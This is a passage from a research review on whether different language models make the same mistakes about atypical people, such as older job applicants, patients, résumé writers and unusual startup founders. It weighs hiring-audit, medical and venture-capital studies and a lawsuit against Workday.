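Language models convert text into long lists of numbers called internal representations. Different models may develop similar representations as they improve, and might then make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* suggests this may explain its results, including the link between accuracy and shared error. It cites Jha and colleagues, who translated one model's representations into another's, and Wolfram and Schein, who found consistent activity at similar depths in different networks.

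It is less clear why convergence would leave models with the same errors rather than fewer. One possible reason is that training smooths over rare details. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* mentions theoretical work in which standard training methods push a model toward the average of its data and dampen sharp variations. If every model lost the finest details first, different models could miss the same details.

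Two models could represent the cook's line identically and still give it different weight in their verdicts. Similar representations may also result from similar training text, in which case convergence would not be a separate cause of shared misses. To show that it is a separate cause, researchers would need to compare equally accurate models trained on different text. The explanation would fail if pairs with more similar representations did not share more misses. It currently has the weakest support of the five explanations because none of this work connects representations to particular overlooked cases.

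### Telling the causes apart

Several causes may combine to make a model omit an exception. A base model might correctly give the exception a 10% chance, post-training might reduce that to 1%, and a user who asked for the most likely answer would then not see it. If another company's model went through the same steps, nobody could tell from the two final answers which step mattered most.

Spiro lists shared data, post-training and similar architecture as possible reasons for correlated forecasts but does not try to separate them. Most of the other evidence is also correlational. The retraining test by Kandpal and colleagues and the experiment by Jang and colleagues are exceptions because they changed a suspected cause directly. Jang and colleagues added different amounts of the change that post-training makes to a model's parameters. With none of the change, one Qwen model's most probable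 answer had an average probability of 59%, and with all of it, 95%. Extra training on computer code did not narrow answers in this way, so further training in general does not explain the effect.

These experiments are good evidence that rare text is harder to learn from and that post-training narrows the range of a model's answers, but neither measured whether different models miss the same atypical cases.

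Researchers could find out by giving the matched triples to open models from several developers at every stage of training. They can include base models by reading the probability of each possible verdict, as Nik Khah and Bahreini did, instead of requiring a written answer. They would also need to estimate the probability each model assigns to the cook excelling. If that probability is high but the model still rejects her, the problem is in the decision rule. If the decisive line raises the probability in the base model but not in the assistant, the problem comes from post-training. If it raises the probability in neither, the problem began before post-training, and training new models on different text would be the only way to tell whether shared data or converging representations caused it.

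## Do models misjudge older people who do not fit the pattern?

Age is a good test of how models treat exceptions because résumés and medical records usually show it, and because people seem to differ more from one another as they get older. When the members of a group differ more, the group's average is a less reliable guide to any one of them.

### How much older people differ

Suppose a job requires a score of 110 on some test, and 70-year-olds average 92. About 3.6% of them qualify if their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and about 11.5% qualify if it is 15. Exceptions are about three times as common in the second case, but a judge who goes by the average misses all of them in both.

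Gerontologists widely believe that variation grows with age. Kuchel, Fortinsky and Ferrucci (2020), in *Heterogeneity of Aging*, note that most studies report only average differences between age groups, but most of those that examine variation find an increase. *Challenges and opportunities of psychological aging research* cites a review by Nelson and Dannefer in which only 54 of 127 studies of aging reported any measure of variation, and 65% of those 54 found that it rose with age.

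The increase may be smaller than these counts suggest. *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* attributes some of it to unrepresentative samples and the statistical properties of test scores. The pattern also matters less for job applicants in their fifties than for patients in their eighties. According to *Individual Differences in Developmental Change*, studies that follow the same people over time find that most mental abilities hold up until the sixties or later. A model that rates a 55-year-old lower for presumed mental decline is therefore probably wrong about the whole age group, including its exceptional members.

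### The same applicant with two graduation years

In the most thorough hiring test, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026, *Monocultural Biases*) gave language models from ten developers a job vacancy and two short applicant profiles, and asked which applicant to interview. They generated the vacancies and profiles from large collections of online job advertisements and career profiles, covering 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. Each profile listed a name, a job title, a degree, a school with a graduation year, and a few skills.

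The researchers then made eight versions of one profile in each pair, changing only the name and the graduation year. Each name suggested a black or white man or woman. The year implied an age of 22 to 35 or 45 to 58, which the paper labels under 40 and over 40. Each model judged every version 20 times, with the order of the two profiles reversed half the time. The researchers tested both the base model and the post-trained assistant this way, for 121,600 choices each.

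The base models chose older applicants 2.1 percentage points less often than younger ones. Post-training widened this gap by 3.6 points on average. The gap grew in eight of the ten models, most in IBM's Granite 4, where it went from zero to 10 points. It shrank slightly in Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5. Post-training also made the models slightly more likely to choose black and female applicants, but one or two unusual models accounted for much of that change.

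The researchers also tested one of the ten models, Olmo, before post-training and after each stage of it. Its age penalty was 5.1 points in the base model, 10.1 after it learned to imitate examples, 9.4 after it learned from preferences, and 9.3 at the end. The increase came before the preference stage, so typicality bias in that stage can't explain it in this model. Olmo's largest improvement in choosing applicants whose qualifications matched the vacancy also came in the imitation stage, so skipping that stage would be a poor remedy.

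### Agreement about merit and agreement about age

Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose her in fewer than half of their trials. Post-training raised the share of such applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%. Because one of the two applicants loses each comparison, ten models choosing independently at random would exclude about 1% of applicants (11/1,024), while ten identical models would exclude about half.

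Agreement between models is not a problem if they all picked the better applicant. To distinguish shared bias from agreement about merit, the researchers calculated two correlations. Suppose a model chooses an applicant in 70% of trials when his graduation year is 2015 and in 60% when it is 1995. The average, 65%, measures how highly the model rates him apart from his age, and the 10-point drop measures the effect of age.

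For the correlation meant to capture merit, the researchers averaged each applicant's results over all eight versions and checked whether two models' averages rose and fell together across applicants. For the correlation in bias, they subtracted the result for the young white male version from each of the others and checked whether the two models had similar differences.

Post-training raised the correlation in averages by 0.38 and the correlation in bias by only 0.09. Bone and colleagues conclude that the models mostly came to agree on who was better qualified, and that this agreement drove most of the rise in exclusion. Bias also affected who was excluded, with rates of 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. Even 14.5% is more than twice the base models' overall rate, so removing the age penalty would undo only part of the increase.

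There is stronger evidence that the models agreed than that they agreed about merit. The applicants were invented, so nobody knows which of them would have done the job better. The researchers measured qualifications by how closely the wording of an applicant's job title, degree and skills matched the vacancy. By that measure, the ship's cook would look like a poor data analyst however good her forecasting system was. Post-training may therefore have made the models better at finding conventional applicants, who are not always the best ones.

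These measures of fit also explained only 16.5% of the variation in the post-trained models' choices, up from 9.3% for the base models, so the models could have agreed for many other reasons. If they all overlooked the same unusual qualification, they would do so in all eight versions of a profile, and the correlation would rise just as it would if they had all judged the applicant well.

The study also tested only mid-sized open models, with 14 to 35 billion parameters, and required them to answer with just a name, so the results may not hold for the strongest models when they can reason. The profiles were only a few lines long. Only the graduation year changed, and a 55-year-old with the job title and skills of a 28-year-old may look like someone whose career has stalled. Some of the penalty could come from that impression rather than from age itself.

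The exclusion rate also depends heavily on how the question is asked. When the researchers asked for a rating from 1 to 10 instead of a choice, post-training lowered older applicants' ratings by only 0.075 points relative to younger applicants' ratings, but exclusion rates ranged from 47% to 55% across demographic groups for the post-trained models, compared with less than 1% for the base models. The 17.3% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of real applicants whom every employer would reject.

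### A group penalty or a missed exception

A model can rate everyone over a certain age lower, or it can fail to account for evidence that an older person is exceptional. Suppose an older applicant's application for a programming job includes a line saying she rebuilt her employer's main software last year. The table gives invented chances of an interview with and without that line.

| Application | Age 30 | Age 55, model with a group penalty | Age 55, model that misses exceptions |
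|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 50% | 44% | 50% |
| With the line | 80% | 74% | 56% |
| Gain from the line | 30 points | 30 points | 6 points |

The model with a group penalty lowers every older applicant's chances by six points but gives the line its full weight. The model that misses exceptions gives the line little weight when the applicant is 55. It treats ordinary applicants of both ages equally, so an audit that varied only age would not detect this. Adding six points to every older applicant's chances would correct the group penalty, but under the second model, the exceptional older applicant's chances would still be far below those of her younger equivalent.

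Bone and colleagues found a group penalty. They did not test for missed exceptions, since none of their profiles was designed to include decisive evidence against a stereotype. They checked whether the effect of age varied with race and gender, but not whether good qualifications counted for less when the applicant was older.

Other researchers could check this with the prompts Bone and colleagues published, by comparing how much a closer match to the vacancy helps older and younger applicants. But a close match is a conventional qualification, so a test of exceptions would need matched triples like those for the ship's cook, with an early and a late graduation year for each version.

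### What models assume about age

A model may also assume a person's age when nobody has stated it. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that women appear younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, and that nine language models make the same association. US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women at work.

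The researchers also had ChatGPT write about 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, using typical men's and women's names. According to a press release from Nature Asia, ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average. It also gave the women less experience and rated older men's résumés higher.

This finding may be compatible with the penalty that Bone and colleagues found. Older applicants in ChatGPT's résumés could also have more experience, which an employer might reasonably value, while those in the hiring experiment had the same titles and skills as the younger applicants. The studies also used different models. A model could reward the experience that usually comes with age and still penalize age when everything else is equal.

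Asking models for their opinions gives yet another result. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether organizations benefit more from hiring younger workers, and then asked the same about older workers. All ten rejected the claim in favor of younger workers, and nine leaned toward older workers overall. The hiring experiment used a different set of models, which may explain some of the contrast. Still, an employer who checks a model for age bias by asking its opinion could easily be reassured by a model that passes over older applicants.

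Human recruiters also discriminate against older applicants. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which researchers sent employers matched applications. The meta-analysis found that discrimination against older candidates was at least as severe as discrimination against ethnic minorities. Models may have learned this bias from people, and replacing a model with a recruiter would not necessarily help an older applicant.

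### Fit patients of advanced age

The case for considering more than age is especially strong in medicine. *Frailty Scores and Ethical Decision‐Making in Critical Care* points out that some people in their nineties remain highly independent while some younger people are very frail, and it rejects refusing intensive care because of an age limit alone. *Admission to intensive care* recommends using frailty, other illnesses, organ function and what the patient could do before admission to judge the likely benefit of intensive care.

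*Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026) came closest to testing whether a model misjudges older people who do not fit the pattern. The researchers asked a version of GPT-5 to choose between two patients in 30,618 comparisons, such as which one should get an early appointment with a specialist. They told the model that both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit. It was still 8.9 percentage points less likely to choose a 90-year-old than a 60-year-old, after the researchers accounted for the order of the patients and their other characteristics. It treated 30-year-olds and 60-year-olds about the same.

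A 90-year-old with the prognosis of a 60-year-old is an atypical case. If the model had fully used the instructions, it could not have chosen the younger patient on medical grounds. It could have applied a moral rule instead, since some ethicists think that people who have lived fewer years deserve priority. The forced choice may also have exaggerated the effect, because the model could not call a tie or draw lots, so even a faint preference could determine the choice. The model chose the patient listed first 77% of the time.

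The instructions also only stated that the patients were equal, without giving the kind of evidence a doctor would see, such as that a 90-year-old walks every day and lives alone. Gandhi and Balas did not include a version without the statement, so we can't tell how much weight, if any, GPT-5 gave it.

Other medical results are mixed. *MedVoiceBias* (2025) tested six models that process speech, four of which recommended surgery at different rates depending on the patient's age. One recommended it for 73.5% of elderly patients, with a gap of 11.8 points between age groups. When asked to reason step by step, five of the six models showed an age difference, though the average difference fell from 4.9 to 3.7 points. By contrast, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review of earlier research, cites a study by Andreadis and colleagues in which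 a GPT model recommended urgent care more often to older people.

Neither difference shows that a model misjudged an exception, because age can affect both the risks of surgery and the danger of waiting. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would vary age and fitness separately and include patients such as a fit 85-year-old and a frail 60-year-old. If a model's advice followed age rather than fitness, it would be overlooking the exceptions.

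### Mobley v. Workday

A US court is considering a claim of age bias in screening software. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). Workday says more than 11,500 organizations use its software, so a bias in one of its tools could affect applications to many employers.

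The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate. In May 2025, it provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, a judge refused to remove claims under California law, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to reject proposed nationwide classes that it says would include millions of applicants. The court will hear the first request on March 9, 2027, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. If the court grants it, the group's members will have to sue individually.

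According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age group. It also says that the three disputed tools came from two companies that trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether and how to use them. The tools may still reject the same people. Testing this would require running the same applications through each tool with the settings that employers used.

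Two of the tools compare applications with job openings, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. None of these tasks requires a language model, so the case may reveal little about the models tested above. The age claim is also about a penalty on people over 40 as a group. Even if the applicants prove it, someone would have to read individual applications to learn whether the software overlooked evidence that an older applicant was exceptional.

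## Does AI screening reject the same job applicants everywhere?

Screening tools reject some applicants repeatedly, more often than they would if their decisions were independent. Showing that those applicants deserved a better outcome is much harder. No study appears to have measured how often several models all reject a strong applicant with an unusual background. Most of the evidence is about applicants in general, and the largest set of real decisions comes from software that was not a language model.

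### Twenty employers and sixty applicants

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* includes a simulated job market. Twenty language models from five companies, most or all of them from 2024 or earlier, rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. In the simulation, every employer posts the same job and interviews the 15 applicants its model rates highest.

If 20 employers picked their interviewees at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75^20). When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, or 12 of the 60. If all 20 had used one model, they would have interviewed the same 15 people and left out the other 45, or 75%. Using different models therefore left out far fewer people, but it did not make the employers' decisions independent. Somewhat more people got no interview when employers were limited to one company's models, or to each company's newest,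 than when they chose from all 20.

The 20% figure does not measure mistakes, because perfect judges would also reject many of the same people. Twenty of them would all choose the best 15 applicants and leave out the other 75%, and 20 copies of a bad judge would leave out the same share. The researchers accept that it is reasonable to exclude some applicants whose résumés are a poor fit, but they did not adjust the figure for this.

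The figure also depends on assumptions about the market. Real employers post different jobs, and someone who is wrong for one may be right for another, so assuming a single job probably makes exclusion look more common than it is. Assuming that employers interview a quarter of applicants has the opposite effect, because many interview far fewer. If each employer interviewed 5%, about 36% of applicants would get no interview from any of the 20 employers even if every choice were random (0.95^20).

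To look for shared errors, the researchers rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs themselves and subtracted their ratings from the models'. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. But both differences use the same human rating, so, as with Spiro's forecasts, some of that correlation would appear even if the models' errors were unrelated. For example, if the researchers rated an applicant too low and both models rated the applicant correctly, the researchers' mistake would count as an error shared by the models.

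### When each employer can hire one person

The researchers also ran a version in which each employer had one job to fill and could turn to other applicants if its favorites took other jobs. The highest-rated applicants were less likely to find work when all employers shared one randomly chosen model than when employers used different models. These applicants did best when employers used each AI company's latest model. Those models agreed with one another more than a random selection did, but their greater accuracy apparently outweighed this.

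That is reassuring for people whose strengths are easy to see. But the researchers judged applicants from the same résumés as the models, so if both missed an applicant's merit, that applicant would not count as strong.

Applying to more employers helped less when employers agreed on whom to hire. With random hiring, someone who applied to 30 employers was about seven times as likely to find work as someone who applied to one. When all employers used the same model, that person was only about twice as likely. Hedden and Raghavan point out that using the same model doesn't change how many people are left without work if the numbers of jobs and applicants are fixed.

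### Four million real applications

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. One company, pymetrics, had scored them all. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, planning and processing speed. Pymetrics's tools were not language models and did not read résumés.

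For each client, pymetrics took the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role and trained a classifier to distinguish them from the results of random people in its database. Applicants who scored above 0.5 got a recommendation, and employers typically rejected the rest without further review. Someone who would excel at the job but plays the games differently from current staff would therefore tend to score badly.

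Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. Positions rejected 41.8% of their applicants on average, so independent decisions would have left about 3% without one (0.418^4). Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, got no recommendation. If the decisions had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one, even if every position had rejected half of its applicants (0.5^10 is about 0.1%).

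Some of this repetition has simple causes. pymetrics kept each person's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so one poor set of results could affect almost a year of applications. The 1,746 positions also shared only 555 models. Few applicants were scored by the same model at two different employers, but some may have been scored by it twice at one employer, and a model always gives the same score to the same game results. People who find a job also usually stop looking, so those who applied ten times probably include an unusually large number who kept getting rejected.

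The records also show that at 10.6% of the positions with enough data, the software recommended Black applicants less than four-fifths as often as the most favored group. Four-fifths is a common US threshold for investigating discrimination. When the researchers pooled all the positions, no racial group fell below it. New York City's guidance on auditing hiring tools appears to call for pooled data, so an official audit could miss these disparities.

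### Would applying more widely have helped?

These classifiers always give the same answer to the same game results, so Bommasani and colleagues could find out whether people would have passed the screening for jobs they never applied for. They had pymetrics score a random sample of 939 applicants with 495 of its models. No applicant failed every model, and the least successful passed 52, or 11%. But a sample of 939 can't rule out rare cases. As many as 0.3% of applicants could fail every model without one turning up in the sample, which would be about 10,000 of the 3.4 million people in the records.

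Nobody applies for 495 jobs in every industry and on several continents, so the researchers built a more realistic set of models for each applicant. If an applicant had applied for job A, and anyone else had applied for both A and B, they added the model for job B to that applicant's set. The average set contained 145 models. They then drew models at random from these sets and counted how many people failed every model drawn for them.

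The share of people who failed every time fell below 0.1% only when each person faced 25 models. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough. This is stronger evidence than the finding that 21 people failed ten times, because it comes from a random sample that includes people who found work quickly. But it relies on one set of game results per person, so it can't separate the effect of similar models from the effect of judging someone repeatedly on the same evidence. Also, applicants who pass a model still have to get past a human recruiter.

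### Do employers with separate systems disagree more?

To check whether repeated rejection is normal in any job market, Bommasani and colleagues used data from a 2022 study by Kline, Rose and Walters, who had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that data looked unconnected. Of the applicants with four applications, 28.9% heard back from nobody, compared with an expected 33.3%. Of those with ten, 3.2% heard back from nobody, compared with an expected 6.4%. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of repeated rejections they found at pymetrics may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

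The comparison is too weak to support this. Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be about equally appealing, so that employers' reactions to details such as a name or club membership would be easier to see. Employers therefore had very little basis for agreeing on whom to reject. Real applicants differ much more, so sensible employers will repeatedly reject the weaker ones even if they have never shared software.

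Suppose each employer rejects half of all applicants, but weak applicants, who make up half the pool, have an 80% chance of rejection each time and the rest have a 20% chance. A baseline that uses only the average rejection rate predicts that 0.1% of people who apply to ten employers will be rejected by all of them. The actual share would be 5.4% (half of 0.8^10), which is more than the 4% at pymetrics, even though the employers in this example share nothing except an ability to recognize weak applicants. Ignoring differences in applicant quality makes employers look more connected than they are, just as ignoring differences in the difficulty of exam questions does for models.

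The data also have smaller problems. Kline and colleagues rarely sent exactly the same résumé twice, so Bommasani and colleagues had to treat applications with the same name and traits as coming from one person. Some of the 108 companies probably used screening software, so their decisions were not purely human.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality, so they can't say whether the people pymetrics always rejected would have been good at the jobs. A fair comparison would follow real people through applications to employers that use separate systems. US agencies can't currently do this because the employment data they collect doesn't link one person's results across employers.

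### Career gaps and other unusual histories

Neither the simulation nor the pymetrics records show which applicants have unusual backgrounds. Studies of such applicants usually test how one model, or the average model, responds to a single feature.

Employment gaps have attracted the most attention. *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* (NYU Tandon School of Engineering, 2023) describes research by Siddharth Garg's team, which found that language models may screen out qualified applicants because of maternity-related gaps. *MSBA research examines bias in AI résumé screening* (Moone, 2026) reports a University of Illinois student project that also found gaps may lower applicants' scores.

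When asked for their opinion, however, all ten models in *BiasLab* agreed that people with employment gaps perform as well as people without them. According to the paper, no known published study has established whether this is true. If it is true, marking people down for a gap is a group penalty like the one for age, which is a separate fault from overlooking an exceptional applicant.

Older findings may also be out of date. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applied Kline and colleagues' method to 14 language models. The only 2023 model favored applicants with white-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points, about the same gap as among human employers. Every model released since then showed either no gap or a preference for Black applicants of up to 3 points. If models' treatment of race can reverse within a year or so, a 2023 result about career gaps is weak evidence about a model an employer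 would use now.

A 2024 study by Glazko and colleagues, cited by Keita and colleagues, comes closer to the problem of the ship's cook. Adding disability-related awards to a résumé lowered GPT-4's ranking of it, although an award should normally help an applicant or at worst make no difference. The study tested only one model, so it can't show whether such a résumé would be rejected everywhere.

Keita and colleagues' own experiment shows that different models can favor the same group. They gave five models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with identical work history, education and skills. All five models' salary estimates averaged higher for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8%. Part of the difference came from wording the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The experiment measured salary estimates rather than rejections, and a gap this small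 would rarely determine whether an applicant is rejected.

There is less evidence about education and almost none about career changers. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) tested 12 models with four types of educational background. Comparing average scores across backgrounds can show a preference for one kind of degree, but not whether all 12 models reject the same excellent applicant without a degree.

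Algorithms might help some unusual applicants. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research, including Cowgill's study of résumé screening, as evidence that following an algorithm's recommendations can lead employers to non-traditional or better applicants. That work predates screening by today's language models, but it is still a reason not to assume that human recruiters would have noticed the cook.

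### The same qualifications in different words

An applicant with an ordinary career can have an unusual résumé. In Chen and Xiao's experiment, the six small open models changed between 28.5% and 45.6% of their comparisons when only the wording of the résumés changed.

Layout damage affected Qwen2.5-7B the most, changing 47% of its comparisons. Polished prose changed 40%, paragraphs in place of lists 38%, and extra wordiness 25%. These figures are only a rough guide because the model ranked the stronger applicant higher just 56% of the time. With simple keyword matching, only 4% to 5% of comparisons changed, but the rewrites had kept most of the keywords, and this method ranked the stronger applicant higher less than half the time.

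Sensitivity to presentation could make an applicant more or less likely to be rejected everywhere. If models react differently to a scrambled layout, an applicant who fails at one employer may get through at the next. If all models mark it down, she will fail everywhere, because she sends the same file to every employer. Chen and Xiao did not test whether the models' decisions changed for the same applicants.

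Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* tested two commercial recruitment platforms and found both random scores and a consistent preference. In early 2026, the campaign group created ten identical job listings on each platform and applied to them with ten copies of the same CV. The copies received different scores. On Talenteria, which uses ChatGPT for some of its screening, the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. Such erratic scoring makes an applicant less likely to be rejected everywhere, but only because luck plays a larger part.

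The group also had ChatGPT write CVs based on the language of the job description. These CVs named no specific employers or universities, yet both platforms tended to score them above the human-written ones. The test covered only two occupations, technologist and legal officer, so it does not establish how common the preference is. But a tool that rewards CVs for repeating the job description's language could easily undervalue the ship's cook, since no advertisement for a data analyst would mention stocking a fleet.

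Language models may also prefer their own writing. Feedbagel's *Study Finds AI Hiring Tools Favor AI-Generated Resumes Over Human-Written Ones* summarizes an experiment in which models favored résumés they had written over those written by people or other models. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants. If this holds widely, people who write their own résumés could be at a disadvantage across employers, even if those employers use models with different preferences.

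### Shared errors about the better applicant

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* comes closest to measuring whether models make the same mistakes about applicants whose relative merit is known. The researchers wrote résumés for real job advertisements and added or removed one to three relevant qualifications. Nine models had to choose the better applicant in each pair or decline to choose.

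GPT-5 chose correctly 98% to 99% of the time when the two applicants differed by three qualifications, and 83% to 90% of the time when they differed by one. More than half of the nine models made the same mistake 13% of the time when the applicants differed in education, and 12% of the time when they differed in soft skills such as curiosity.

Many of these shared mistakes were probably refusals to choose rather than choices of the weaker applicant, since refusals made up 93% of the typical model's errors. A refusal does little harm if a recruiter then reads both résumés, but if no one does, the better applicant could lose an interview. Models also did worse with real résumés that people had posted on Reddit. The average share of correct choices fell by 9 percentage points, and unjustified refusals rose by 10.

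None of this tests whether models can recognize the merit of an applicant like the ship's cook. In every pair, the better applicant had all of the weaker one's relevant qualifications and at least one more, so a model could choose correctly by counting qualifications. The cook lacks the usual degree and job titles, and her case depends on whether one unusual achievement makes up for that.

The simulated job market could test this if its applicants came from matched triples that a human panel had checked, and if its employers posted different jobs. How many more interviews applicants get with the decisive line would show whether the models detect it. The number of applicants who have the line but get no interviews would show how many the whole market misses.

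## Does AI steer investors away from unusual companies?

Venture capital funds buy stakes in startups, hoping that a few will grow enormously. Before today's language models, funds that adopted screening software got better at avoiding failures but backed fewer of the rare huge successes. The effect of language models is less clear, because most research on them tests their predictions rather than the choices of funds that use them.

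### Why one miss can outweigh many failures

A survey by several business schools found that 45% of venture investments failed or returned less than twice the amount invested, while 9% returned more than ten times that amount (TechRound, *45% of European VC investments fail*).

Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 20 companies. Ten return nothing, nine return $2 million each and one returns $50 million, so the fund ends up with $68 million. If it had turned down the company that returned $50 million and kept the $1 million, it would have $19 million, less than it started with. Missing that company would cost the fund $49 million, as much as it would lose on 49 investments that returned nothing.

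Huge successes are also very rare. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) counts a startup as successful if it raised more than $500 million, or if it was acquired or went public at a valuation above that. It estimates that 1.9% of American startups reach that level, so accuracy is even less useful as a measure here than in hiring.

A fund can't protect itself by backing every odd proposal. The European funds received an average of 851 proposals a year and invested in 6% of them.

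### Funds that adopted screening software

The main evidence that software changes what investors back comes from *Data-driven Investors* (Bonelli, 2023). Dozens of venture funds had built platforms that track startups and score their prospects using patterns in data on earlier startups. Bonelli measured how familiar a new startup's business was by comparing its written description with those of startups in the same industry that venture funds had already backed.

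HEC Paris' *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs* (2025), an interview with Bonelli, reports that adopters became better at picking startups that survived and raised more money, but only among familiar businesses. They also moved more of their investments into such businesses and became less likely to back startups that later went public or obtained highly cited patents. The interview gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it doesn't show whether adopters made more or less money overall.

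Funds that buy software may differ from other funds in many ways, so Bonelli needed a reason for some funds to adopt it that was unrelated to those differences. He used the launch of Amazon's cloud computing service, which made it cheaper to start software and web companies. Funds interested in those industries then had more startups to look through and more reason to automate the work. If these funds changed their investments more than others did, their use of software is a plausible cause.

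The weak point is that cheap computing also changed the startups themselves. It may have produced many similar web companies, which could have made portfolios in those industries more alike even if investors had used no software to choose them. Bonelli's abstract appropriately calls the variation only "plausibly exogenous".

The software may have reduced the number of huge successes by shifting investments toward familiar startups, without making anyone worse at judging unusual companies. Suppose 3% of novel startups and 1% of familiar ones become huge successes, and a fund picks at random within each group. With 50 investments of each kind, it can expect two huge successes. If it moves 20 investments from novel to familiar startups and still picks at random, it can expect only 1.6.

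Mazet Sonilhac, in *Looking at venture capitalists in the rearview mirror*, points out that such software is backward-looking by design, since it learns from past startups, and that it may fail on ones that differ radically from them. In that case the software lacks the relevant evidence rather than ignoring it. A language model need not share this limit, because it can read a business plan and draw on text about much more than startups. Bonelli wrote the first version of his study in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so his results concern earlier machine learning and don't show whether language models do better.

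### What investors overlook without software

Investors who rely on their own judgment also favor the familiar. *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices* (Lyonnet and Stern, 2025) uses French administrative data to build a model that predicts how new companies will perform. Venture investors backed some companies that predictably did badly and passed over others that predictably did well. They favored founders who were men, had attended elite schools and were based in Paris. Such founders did succeed more often, but not by enough to justify how strongly investors favored them.

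The French data avoid part of the selective labels problem, since a company can carry on after a venture fund rejects it. The comparison is still imperfect because a venture fund's money and advice can change how a company turns out. According to Institutional Investor's *Venture Capitalists Are Making Predictably Bad Investments*, an American study by Diag Davenport also found mistakes that an algorithm could predict. The study covered startups that went through leading training programs between 2009 and 2016.

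Software can help founders whom investors usually overlook. In *Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data-Driven Venture Capitalists*, Crumling (2024) examined whether data tools lead American funds to invest outside their usual networks. She treated a fund as data-driven from the year it hired its first data scientist or similar employee. In a summary for the European Corporate Governance Institute, she reports that such funds made about 20% more investments a year outside the main venture capital regions or their own specialist industries. They were especially likely to back first-time founders, founders without elite degrees, and startups in regions with little venture capital.

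Growth might lead funds both to hire data scientists and to invest outside their networks, so Crumling compared data-driven funds with funds that were also growing, having hired a new partner in the same year. The data-driven funds did not increase their total number of investments more than the others did, but they shifted more of them outside their networks.

Crumling's and Bonelli's results can both be true because they define "unusual" differently. Bonelli measures whether a business resembles earlier ones, while Crumling looks at where the company is, what industry it is in and who founded it. Software could easily lead a fund to a first-time founder in rural Ohio whose accounting program resembles many earlier ones, but it might not help a founder with an entirely new kind of product.

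The two studies' findings about huge successes are harder to reconcile. Crumling reports that the data-driven funds' investments outside their networks were more likely than their other investments to end in a stock-market listing or a high-quality acquisition. But this applies only to companies that survived the early funding rounds, and the investments outside the networks were no more likely than the others to get that far. The studies also identify adopters differently, one by the platforms the funds built and the other by the people they hired, so the findings may partly describe different funds.

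### Nine thousand anonymous founders

Saïd Business School's *Algorithms are deciding which startups get seen by venture capitalists* reports that AI now filters many proposals before any partner in the fund looks at them. A startup that the software rejects may never reach a human investor, so the number of good proposals a model rejects matters for unusual founders.

VCBench tests this with the careers of 9,000 founders, mostly of American companies started between 2010 and 2018. Of these, 810 (9%) succeeded by the $500 million standard. The profiles include only what was known before the company began, such as degrees, previous jobs and earlier companies. Nine language models had to predict which founders would succeed. The table shows five of the models, with counts derived from the study's results for six groups of founders. The percentages are averages over those groups, so they don't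 match the counts exactly.

| Model | Founders picked | Successful founders found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 42 | 24 | 59.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5 | about 64 | 35 | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | about 450 | 131 | 29.1% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 2,770 | 478 | 17.2% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 4,440 | 560 | 12.6% | 69.1% |

GPT-5 missed more than 95% of the successful founders, largely because it picked only about 64 people. Even if all of them had succeeded, it would have missed 92%. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked almost half of all the founders, so it was bound to find many successful ones, but the success rate among its picks was only slightly above the 9% that random choice would give.

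The models' recall therefore differs mostly because some models are stricter than others. The results don't show whether GPT-5 would have found more successful founders than either Gemini model if it had said yes more often. A fairer test would ask every model to rank the founders and then compare, say, their top 500.

The models' strictness also makes it hard to interpret how often they all miss the same successful founder. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 missed 97%, 95.7% and 93% of successful founders, so all three would miss the same one 86% of the time even if their errors were independent (0.97 × 0.957 × 0.93). Evidence of a shared blind spot would be a joint miss rate above 86%, but Chen and colleagues did not compare which founders the models missed.

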